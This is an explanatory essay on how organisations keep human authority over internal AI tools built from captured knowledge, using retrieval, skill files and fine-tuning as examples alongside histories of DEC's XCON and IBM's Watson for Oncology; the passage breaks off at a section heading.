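# Human authority over internal AI systems built from an organisation's captured knowledge

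## How captured knowledge becomes an AI system, how it fails, and what authority over it requires

An internal AI system is an AI tool that an organisation's own staff use or that runs inside its operations. Examples include a tool that computes risk scores for a hospital's patients and a chat assistant that tells employees how to claim for a train ticket. Many of these tools depend on captured knowledge, which is what the organisation's people know or have decided, recorded in a form a machine can use, such as written procedures, past decisions, chat histories, or examples that experts have marked right or wrong.

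People record only part of what they know, and those records go out of date, so a system built from them will sometimes be wrong. Somebody inside the organisation then needs to be able to demand reasons, change the system, narrow its use or switch it off. Whether anybody can depends partly on job descriptions and budgets. It is also a technical matter, because the form in which the organisation captured the knowledge determines how a correction from someone who knows better reaches the system's next answer.

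### Capturing what people know

Employers tried to capture their workers' knowledge long before they had computers. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, a Financial Times column, Sarah O'Connor describes how the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks on to American factory floors in the early twentieth century to time and record every stage of every job. Taylor wanted a systematic written account of skills that workers had passed on by word of mouth. O'Connor argues that employers of white-collar professionals now face a similar task. She quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why some of the knowledge they want is very hard to write down.

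Capture does not always need an interview or a stopwatch. Matthew Call, who teaches management at Texas A&M University, described in a February 2026 essay in Mint how AI tools embedded in a company's office software can record the prompts, documents and queries of everyone who works in it. His example is an engineer tracing a system crash. The record may hold the eventual fix, and also which questions the engineer asked first and how the search narrowed when early attempts failed. (Call writes about what such systems can collect. How much of it companies go on to use is less clear.)

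Four forms of capture carry most of this knowledge into working systems: hand-written rules, searchable documents, skill files and fine-tuned models.

### Hand-written rules

Rules are the oldest of these. A developer asks an expert how she decides and writes her answers as conditions and actions: if a claim is over £25 and has no receipt, send it to a manager. The software compares each new case with the conditions and carries out the matching action. Anyone who disputes an output can, at least in principle, trace it to the line that produced it. Fixing an error means editing that line, testing the result and releasing the new version, which applies from the next case.

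Editing a rule takes minutes, but once there are many rules, finding the right one and testing the change can take far longer, because two rules may match the same case and changing one can alter when the other applies. Rules also contain only what the expert managed to put into words.

### Documents and retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that the system looks up in the organisation's documents. Software first splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When someone asks a question, the system converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. This process does not change the model's weights, which are the internal numbers set during training.

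*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, tested what this means for corrections. The researchers built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. Replacing the index changed the answers without any retraining, which makes the system much easier to correct, but a system with an old index will keep giving old answers.

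A company needs three steps to make a correction of this kind, and it is easy to stop after the first. It has to replace the document, re-index it, and clear any copies the system has stored elsewhere. Re-indexing is necessary because the system searches the index and not the original file. AWS's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, a manual page for one of Amazon's commercial cloud services, tells customers to sync the index each time they add, change or remove a file. The sync covers only the files that changed, so it need not take long. The page also describes a setting that keeps indexed passages in the store after a customer deletes the data source they came from, so deleting a source may not remove its content from the system's answers.

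When a document is updated, removing the old version from the index matters as much as adding the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally close in meaning to an employee's question, so a search by meaning alone cannot tell them apart. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a question about one version of the programming tool Node.js retrieves passages from three versions, which disagree. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026) cites earlier work in which outdated evidence lowered accuracy even when current evidence was available. The remedy is to leave superseded versions out of the index, which *ContextNest* (2026) treats as the mark of a properly configured system.

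One outdated document can make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, across medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They counted a failure only where a model answered correctly unaided and incorrectly after seeing the outdated document. Without an instruction to trust the document, this happened with 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With an instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Company assistants often have such an instruction because they are meant to answer from the company's own documents. More capable models are not obviously safer. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had right.

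In the same experiments, telling the models the dates of the document and the question changed little. Once the researchers stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. If a retired document has to stay in the store, it would therefore help to state on it explicitly when it stopped applying. However, the tests used public facts that the models already knew correctly. A general model has no independent knowledge of one firm's hotel limit, so there is little reason to expect it to depart from an old policy at all.

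People often overlook stored answers. To save money, some systems return a past answer when a similar question comes in, without consulting the documents again. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, altered the numbers in source documents and then repeated earlier questions. A simple answer store returned wrong answers to 35% of all queries on one set of questions and 51.5% on another. Some of that is ordinary error from a small model, since on the first set the same store was wrong for about 15% of queries even when the questions repeated word for word and the documents had not changed. Shah's remedy checks each stored answer against freshly retrieved passages before reusing it, and cut the two rates to zero and 1.5%. However, it also made the store nearly useless after a document change, with the share of queries it answered on the first set falling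 from 62% to 0.5%. An organisation without such checks has to empty the store by hand whenever a document changes, so someone has to know the store exists.

### Skill files

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other systems, for example by changing code or records, as well as giving answers. A skill file is a reusable package of instructions and tools that tells an agent how to do a task the way a given person or team does it. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), following the AI company Anthropic's definition, describes a skill as a folder with one required file, which contains the skill's name, description and steps. The folder can also include scripts, templates and examples. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), people write skills from their own expertise or derive them from records of earlier runs. Either way, the skill is stored outside the model's weights, in text that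 a person can read.

Correcting a skill is therefore about as quick as correcting a document. The knowledge owner (the person answerable for keeping a body of captured knowledge accurate) edits the file, and the agent follows the new steps the next time it loads the skill. If colleagues have made their own copies, each copy needs the same edit. The skill's description needs as much care as the steps, because the agent uses it to decide when the skill applies.

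Skill files are riskier than documents because an agent acts on them, so a stale skill can change a customer's record rather than just produce a wrong sentence that a reader may notice. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which concerns skills for working with particular pieces of software, warns that when the software changes, a skill may go stale without leaving an error log. People therefore have to check for stale skills, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on agent skills, makes monitoring a stage in every skill's life, followed by revision, replacement or retirement.

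### Fine-tuning on experts' examples

Fine-tuning trains a model further on an organisation's own examples, which changes the model's weights. It suits judgements that experts can make but struggle to explain. A well-documented case comes from the investment firm Bridgewater, which published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* in June 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose training service it used. The paper covers six routine tasks of sorting financial documents, such as deciding whether a news article deserved an investor's attention. General models from the large AI companies averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The model that Bridgewater fine-tuned on its experts' judgements reached 84.7%, above the 80% minimum its investors had set for trusting a model in daily work.

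Before the fine-tuning, the firm's experts wrote detailed instructions that raised the general models from about 50% to the mid-70s, and the best of them to 78.2%. One improvement came from asking for three labels instead of two, so that a small company's share offering could count as relevant but uninteresting. O'Connor's retelling of the experiment is therefore wrong to say that better prompts did not work. Most of the gain came from knowledge that the experts could put into words once somebody asked them properly. Fine-tuning added the last six or seven points, which took the model past the investors' threshold, and the tuned model was also 13.8 times cheaper to run.

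The figures come from the two firms' own testing, as PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* pointed out. Accuracy here means agreement with the firm's own investors, so if they change their minds, the model will keep reproducing the old view until somebody relabels the examples. Even in the test, the model gave about 15 in every 100 documents a label that the investors would not have given.

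In the same project, Bridgewater also corrected captured knowledge before the model went into use. It had first bought labels from non-experts and found that many were wrong. Its team trained a model on those labels, ran it over the same documents, and sent experts only the cases where the model's label differed from the original. This reserved the experts' expensive time for the cases where it was most likely to matter.

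Correcting a fine-tuned model after release is slow because it contains no passage that a knowledge owner can open and change. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that a related technique, which stores a body of facts in small trained modules, gives fast access but requires developers to retrain or rebuild the module to add or revise a fact. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, notes that changing a model's weights is typically more complex and needs more computing than explicitly editing an outside store. To correct a fine-tuned model, somebody has to find the examples that taught it the wrong thing, get experts to relabel them, train it again and then retest it, because new training can make previously correct answers wrong.

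Blocking the model is quick, however. An administrator can withdraw it, go back to an earlier version, or add a rule that sends certain cases to a person before they reach the model. People who know the subject can often repair a fault in rules, documents or skill files the same day. Their only fast remedy for a fine-tuned model may be to limit or stop its use, so it matters much more who has permission to do that.

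### Incomplete, outdated, or out of place

Captured knowledge can be incomplete from the start because experts cannot articulate everything they know, or because nobody asked about the rare case. Sometimes experts also withhold knowledge on purpose. Call, in Mint, describes a regional vice president at an energy company who uses the firm's AI system for required compliance and documentation but develops new analytical approaches in personal tools so that they stay his. O'Connor argues more generally that training a system on employees' expertise requires their consent and active help, and she expects mistrustful workplaces to struggle. A system built in such a workplace may have gaps where the best employees do their best work, and the records alone will not reveal those gaps.

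Knowledge that was correct when captured can also become wrong later. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, which were routine after certain heart attacks until newer guidance withdrew or narrowed the recommendation. The system does not change when this happens, so the tests it passed at launch offer no protection. For models that predict from past data, researchers call this problem dataset shift, a change in the world that makes the past data a poor guide to present cases.

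The remaining kind of failure occurs when an organisation uses a system outside its intended purpose, meaning the task, users and setting for which its makers built and checked it. This can happen even when the captured knowledge is complete and current. Bridgewater's document sorter learned what interests an investor who follows whole economies. If a colleague who buys shares in newly listed companies started to use it, it would filter out the articles she needs, even though every label would still be correct by the standard of the people who trained it. Skill files make it easy to drift from the intended purpose in this way. *Contractual Skills* (2026) observes that a lightweight skill format can hide important governance information, and that once a company's library spreads across sales, finance, risk and engineering, its maintainers need some way to audit whether each skill states its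 boundaries.

These failures need different remedies. Filling a gap takes another conversation with the experts, while correcting an outdated entry means replacing it and finding any stored copies. When a system is used in the wrong setting, somebody has to tell users to stop using it for that task. A person who can edit documents but cannot limit who uses the tool can fix the first two problems but not the third.

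### Question, correct, restrict, stop

Authority over an internal AI system consists of four powers. Questioning the system means demanding reasons or evidence for an output and getting an answer. Correcting it means changing the captured knowledge or the model so that the error does not recur. Restricting it means limiting who may use it, what they may use it for, or what it may do. Stopping it means taking it out of use, temporarily or permanently.

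A person who overrides a system sets aside one output and decides otherwise, while the system keeps running unchanged. Organisations grant this power most readily because using it has no effect beyond the case in hand, though for the person affected by that case it may be all that matters. Overriding does not remove the cause of the error, so staff can use their judgement to override the same wrong answer forty times a week and still have no control over the system.

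*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates real-time oversight, which means changing or halting single outputs, from systemic oversight, which means retraining or redesigning the system or altering how people work with it. It adds a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. In its example, a tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees a false alarm overrides it and corrects that patient's report. The hospital's radiology governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Each needs different information: the radiologist needs the scan, while the committee needs to know how often the tool has been wrong over several months.

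An override can also become useful to others if the radiologist tells the people who hold the other powers about the pattern, as well as correcting the report. They then learn that they need to act. Without a channel for this, each override stays in a patient's file, where they won't see it.

### An invented example: the expenses assistant

A hypothetical firm of 900 people has an assistant that answers questions about expenses. It uses retrieval-augmented generation over a folder of finance policies, and it can approve claims below £200 by itself. On 1 September the finance department replaces the travel policy, cutting the hotel limit from £180 a night to £140. Somebody puts the new policy on the intranet, but the old one stays in the assistant's folder. In October a sales manager asks whether she may book a room at £165. The assistant says this is within the limit, and she books it.

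A claims clerk who has read the new policy spots the bill. He can refuse the extra £25, or pay it because she relied on the firm's tool. Either way he has overridden one output, and the tool will still answer £180 to the next person who asks.

**Question.** The sales manager asks where the £180 came from. The assistant can show the passage, but only a person can say whether it still holds. Here that person is the knowledge owner, the travel policy manager in finance, and the firm gives her two working days to reply. She confirms that the document lapsed on 31 August. If nobody had a duty to answer, the complaint would go to the IT helpdesk, which would find the assistant running normally and close the ticket.

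**Correct.** The policy manager decides that the old document should be removed. An IT administrator deletes it from the folder, re-indexes the folder and clears the stored answers. The clerk then asks the original question again to check that the correction worked. The policy manager also requests a list of everyone who has asked about hotels since 1 September, so that the firm can warn them before they travel. This is the step where nobody is most likely to have full authority to act, because Finance knows which policy applies but can't access the folder, and IT has access but no authority to decide which policy applies. If neither may act alone and nobody brings them together, the old document stays and the clerk keeps correcting claims one at a time.

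**Restrict.** Before the repair is made, the head of finance operations removes the assistant's permission to approve travel claims, since a wrong approval pays out money. She then sets it to refer all travel questions to the expenses desk. It still answers questions about receipts and mileage. If nobody is allowed to restrict the assistant, the firm has to either leave it fully on or turn it off, and will probably leave it on because it is right about most things.

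While checking the folder, the policy manager finds three more lapsed policies, on subjects other than travel, so nobody can vouch for the remaining documents. The finance director, or a named deputy when he is away, takes the assistant out of use until each document's owner has checked it. Staff switch to the fallback procedure, which is to email the expenses desk and consult a two-page summary of the current rules. If nobody in finance has the authority to stop the assistant, the request goes to the project's sponsor, who doesn't know about the hotel limit and has been reporting to the board how many questions the assistant answers. Until the sponsor acts, employees who follow the assistant's advice pay part of their own hotel bills.

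If the firm had fine-tuned a model on several years of past claims decisions, there would be no document to withdraw. The £180 limit would be somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model learned from those claims, so the head of finance operations would have to restrict the model on the first day and keep the restriction in place until the developers had retrained and tested a new version.

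### What an overseer needs

An overseer is a person assigned to watch a system and intervene when it goes wrong, but being assigned the role does not make someone able to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

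- **Causal power**: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them.
- **Self-control**: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions**: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

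The conditions on the list are needed because a person reliably averts a risk only if some action would avert it and the person can perform that action, knows it is needed, and wants to do it. The travel policy manager without access to the folder lacks causal power. The IT administrator lacks epistemic access, because nothing on his screen shows that the policy has lapsed. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer control, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that nobody in the workplace acts on. A feedback form that no one reads is another example.

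They add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make somebody morally responsible for an outcome. A firm that names a manager as responsible for an AI tool but withholds the means to change it therefore exposes her to blame for outcomes she isn't morally responsible for. Gaube and colleagues count this illusion of human control among the worst results of poor design. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link between control and responsibility. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how people felt, and it does not establish that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

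The four conditions describe an individual and rest more on argument than on measurement. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Whether a person in a company meets these conditions depends largely on the company, and four organisational conditions stand out.

The most obvious requirement for oversight is time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests, with 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what their role was and where the system tended to go wrong, so they could focus there. Lack of time also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when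 one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. An employer that sets targets for cases closed per hour, and counts an unexamined approval the same as a careful one, is in effect choosing to limit oversight.

Standing means that when the overseer objects, other people have to respond. Bank supervisors call the strong version effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Independence matters because an overseer's roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must both pick the best candidates and watch the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict when the only way to fix the unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. Standing also has to belong to a specific person. When Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on a hiring system with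 two designated overseers, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly between them that neither would act.

An employee who stops a tool that a senior executive championed takes a personal risk, and needs protection from reprisal. Without it, even someone with full permission to intervene can have good reason never to do so. Reprisal can be as mild as a poor appraisal for low output, or a requirement to justify every override in writing when nobody has to justify accepting the system's output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who expect to file a report after an override may let the output stand when they have no ready explanation, and experts' best judgements are often the ones they find hardest to explain.

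The remaining condition is a fallback procedure. The law can make the power to stop a system explicit, as in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But if an organisation has let the old way of working lapse, moved the staff who knew it and thrown away the forms, the work will not get done once the tool is switched off, and the person with the authority to stop it will hesitate with good reason. In the invented firm, the finance director could switch off the assistant in October because the expenses desk still had staff who knew the rules.

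## XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation: correcting thousands of captured rules

XCON was a program of hand-written rules for checking and completing customers' computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, began using it in January 1980. The rules came from Digital's own engineers and manuals. Mark Stefik, in *Introduction to Knowledge Systems* (1995), counts XCON among the first and best-known systems of its kind. Its builders and maintainers wrote openly about its mistakes and who had to fix them.

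Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list. The VAX-11/780, the first machine that XCON handled, had about 400 supported components in late 1978. A typical system contained around 90, and most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. Some orders left out a necessary part or combined parts that did not work together. Digital's technical editors checked the orders and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines. If they missed an error, it could surface during assembly, in testing or at the customer's site, and Stefik notes that such errors cause costly delays. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the job with ordinary software.

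### Collecting the rules

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led work on the program, which he called R1. As he recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), he began in December 1978 with several days at Digital and two configuration manuals. By April 1979 he had about 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders correctly. From the program's mistakes on harder orders, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, so handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

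Most of the new rules came from showing experts the program's mistakes. When an expert found a fault in a configuration, McDermott and the expert discussed it until they could describe when the program went wrong and what it should have done instead. The expert usually remembered related facts along the way, so one fault could lead to several rules. Asking experts whether they had covered everything was less reliable. They swore that they had for two parts of the task, and McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and his team later had to replace the procedures with rules.

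### How one rule worked

The program kept notes, called working memory, on the order and what it had configured so far. At each step it applied one rule whose conditions matched these notes. Applying the rule changed the notes, so different rules might match at the next step. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

McDermott prints an English translation of a rule named PUT-UB-MODULE-6. The rule applies when the program is placing modules for the Unibus, a shared connection between the computer and its devices, and has chosen one to try. The module must be a multiplexer terminal interface, which connects several terminals, and must not yet have panel space assigned to it. The program must also have on record how many slots the module needs, and must have found a suitable backplane, a slotted board that holds modules, with that many free. The backplane's position and current load must be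 on record too. If all of these conditions are met, the program then checks whether there is panel space for the multiplexer.

An engineer who knew the hardware could read that translation and say whether the rule was right. But changing it meant editing the working version, which was written in OPS4, a specialised programming language. The rule also relies on another group of rules to place the module, so if a module ended up in the wrong place, the mistake might be in this rule, in the rules for panels, or in an earlier rule that had recorded the number of free slots.

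### Why new products made old rules wrong

To take an invented example, if Digital had introduced a terminal interface that needed no panel space, PUT-UB-MODULE-6 would still have matched it, and the program would have searched for space the module did not need. To fix this, a maintainer would have had to add a condition to the rule or write a more specific rule for the new module.

In October 1980, two Digital employees, Ed Orciuch and Bill Brodie, extended XCON to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. Much of the existing knowledge carried over, but McDermott reports that the two machines differed significantly in how their parts could fit together. The maintainers had to work out which rules applied to both machines and which applied only to the first.

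New parts also needed entries in a database of component descriptions, which the rules used. Each entry held eight to ten facts, and Digital had no single source for all of them. Compiling the first complete set, for 420 components, took about three months of one person's work. A correct rule would give a bad result if a part's description was wrong, so people had to maintain both the rules and the descriptions.

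### Reporting and fixing a faulty configuration

Before using the program in its factories, Digital tested it on the 50 most recent orders. During October and November 1979, six experts checked its output in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, only two of which were at the level of detail that human configurers normally worked out. The experts sent faulty rules to McDermott and faulty component descriptions to Vaidis Mongirdas, an engineer at Digital. After the two men fixed the problems, the failed orders ran again with the next batch so the experts could check the corrections.

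Once regular use began in January 1980, the former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became the program's "supervisor". The supervisor examined each set of diagrams and gave only the correct ones to the technicians. The choice was sensible because someone who had done the job by hand could recognise a bad configuration. The supervisor could reject an output but not change the rules. Mongirdas still corrected the component descriptions, and McDermott corrected rules on his monthly visits to Digital, so a known error could remain in the program for weeks.

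From May 1980 Digital built its own maintenance group, which introduced a problem report form. A report then went through these steps:

1. A supervisor at one of the plants saw what looked like a faulty configuration, filled in the form and sent it to the group.
2. Mongirdas decided whether the configuration was really wrong and, if so, what had caused it.
3. If a component description was wrong, the staff who collected product data corrected it.
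4. If a rule was wrong or missing, the programmers changed or added one, working with the engineers who collected the data.
5. If somebody had entered the order incorrectly, or the supervisor had misunderstood a correct configuration, the staff responsible for procedures dealt with it.

McDermott describes no check in this period equivalent to the 1979 rerun of failed orders. He regarded the reports as a form of continuous testing. This relied heavily on the supervisors, who had to notice any new error a repair caused.

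Between May and December 1980, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders processed. McDermott says the reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors and false alarms. Assuming one report per reported order, about 16 orders in every 100 were affected by a wrong or missing rule, and about eight more had nothing wrong with them. People at Digital had expected the program to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the 1979 test, and McDermott writes that the results disturbed many of them. In his view, the program had still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and 50 test cases had been too few to reveal what it lacked.

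By early 1981 McDermott considered the program reliable, but he still worried that its supporters did not realise it would "always make mistakes". They thought of it as a program that would be free of bugs once it was finished. He thought they should treat it as an expert, who goes on learning and is occasionally wrong. On that view, Digital would need people to report and correct errors for as long as it used the program.

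### Correct rules, wrong use

One important complaint was about something the program did as intended. In July 1980 a manager at a plant using it objected that it always added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. But when the plant received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover parts as spares. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and for these the program's diagrams showed a machine that the plant was not going to build.

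McDermott and two colleagues changed the program so that it configured each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing parts. The change involved about 50 rules and took one person less than a month. Checking the rules against the hardware would not have revealed the problem, because the rules described the hardware correctly. Finding and correcting it required someone who knew how the plant worked and could get the maintainers to listen.

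People at Digital also sometimes had information about a customer that the program lacked. Its rules were based on typical use, but a customer buying many nearly identical systems might want them arranged differently. *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* (McDermott and Steele, 1981) explains that the program originally could not change its decisions in response to such information. McDermott and Steele added rules that let people specify how it should configure particular components, so staff could override the usual arrangement for one customer without editing the rules used for everyone else.

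### More rules, and few people who understood them

The maintenance group was to have 12 members in its first year: a manager, three people to collect product data, five programmers to maintain and develop the rules, and three people to improve procedures. All 12 positions were filled by December 1980. The programmers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the successor to OPS4. Stephen Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside Digital, says the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance. During that year, Digital owned the program and employed the people who knew the products, but it still depended on Carnegie Mellon to change many of the rules.

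Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system would quickly become obsolete without updates. When Digital introduced a related program to help its sales staff, the XCON maintainers had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Meanwhile the number of rules kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200 and reported that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. The paper described XCON's performance as satisfactory, but said that the system was becoming harder and harder to change.

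| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| When Digital took over maintenance | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 filled gaps that problem reports had revealed. The rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. Much of the growth therefore came from Digital expanding the program's task, which better reporting could not have prevented.

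McDermott said in 1981 that adding knowledge was straightforward, and that major new abilities had required almost no changes to existing rules. This is consistent with the trouble that Soloway and colleagues reported six years later, because a programmer can add a rule without reading the others but has to understand how they interact to know what the new rule will do. When several rules matched, for example, OPS gave preference to one that used all the information another used, plus more. A new rule for a special case could therefore run in place of an old one that nobody had edited. If the new rule's conditions were slightly too broad, it would also run in cases where the old rule had been right.

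In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in OPS5. They expected the new version to be clearer, but its size surprised McDermott. It had about 500 rules, down from 750, and did more. Some of the reduction came from the new language and from dropping unnecessary tests, but about 150 rules disappeared because the team removed duplication, replaced groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplified the program's methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece had made the program convoluted and harder for people to understand. He expected it to need at least one more rewrite.

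By 1987 Digital had developed RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and was writing XCON's successor in it. The company's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so its engineers developed ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the successor might be to maintain while Digital was still writing it, so they were judging the design's promise. Even a well-organised set of rules would have needed constant updating as the products changed. Wright (1993), who worked on a similar system at AT&T, later called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of Digital's approach.

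### Tracing an error to a rule and a person

Correcting the rules took a lot of effort, but Digital's staff could find out why the program was wrong and explain the reason in words. For example, the early version could not calculate the exact lengths of some cables because it assumed an endlessly long room with all the cabinets in a straight line. Anyone who knew about this assumption could tell which cable lengths to distrust. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon spent about three months replacing it with rules that let users describe the actual room, but a fine-tuned model would have had no written assumption to replace.

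A missing rule was harder to trace than a wrong one because there was no faulty line to find, and the maintainers had to go back to the engineers to learn what the program lacked. But someone was responsible for fixing each kind of fault. When a supervisor reported a bad configuration at the end of 1980 and Mongirdas found that a rule had caused it, Digital had five people whose job was to change that rule.

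## Watson for Oncology: one hospital's judgement used in other hospitals

XCON's knowledge came from engineers at the company that used it. Watson for Oncology, a system IBM sold to hospitals for recommending cancer treatments, instead took its recommendations from specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctors who received its advice worked in places such as Bangkok, Busan and Florida, where the patients, available drugs and treatment guidelines could all be different.

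IBM made its agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering in 2012. By September 2017, it had been selling the system for three years, and more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

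### Capturing the specialists' preferences

STAT's reporters watched three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The group went through descriptions of patients and decided which treatments the system should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). They discussed what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The group also considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but there was little evidence for any of the options. The doctors still had to give an answer, so they used their own judgement where they lacked evidence, and a green recommendation based on judgement looked the same on the screen as one based on evidence.

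Many of the patients used to train Watson for Oncology were invented. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017. According to the presentations, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had devised. Across eight cancers, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without advice from statisticians.

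Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the developers had started with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM then decided synthetic ones were more suitable. Old records show what doctors prescribed under old standards, whereas doctors can give an invented patient the treatment they would choose today. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of outdated knowledge. Its weakness is that the cases cover only situations the doctors thought to invent, and Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want evidence that they resembled real patients. (The two STAT articles do not fit together perfectly here, since the earlier one reports that later bladder cancer sessions would add real cases.)

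The training taught the system which treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred. It took no account of whether patients survived, or lived longer than similar patients. Using real cases would not have changed the kind of knowledge the system contained.

### Preferences that depended on New York

Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called its influence on the system "a very unapologetic bias". He wanted doctors who rarely see a particular cancer to benefit from the experience of colleagues who have treated thousands of patients. This argument is good when there are no decisive trials and every hospital has the same options, but weaker when the best treatment depends on where the patient lives.

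At a 2017 breast cancer conference in South Korea, researchers reported that the country's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer patients. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said that Taiwanese patients often received lower drug doses than Americans, to limit side effects. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists could have been right about all their own patients and still have given these hospitals poor advice. Bank supervisors warn of the same danger when a bank uses a sound model beyond its intended purpose.

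Staff at the receiving hospitals did not always know whose judgement they were getting. A medical director at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said that his team described the system to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. IBM added to the confusion when Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later claimed that she was talking about Watson in general. People who believed the advice reflected a worldwide consensus had little reason to check whether it favoured the way doctors in New York treated patients.

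### Agreement with local tumour boards

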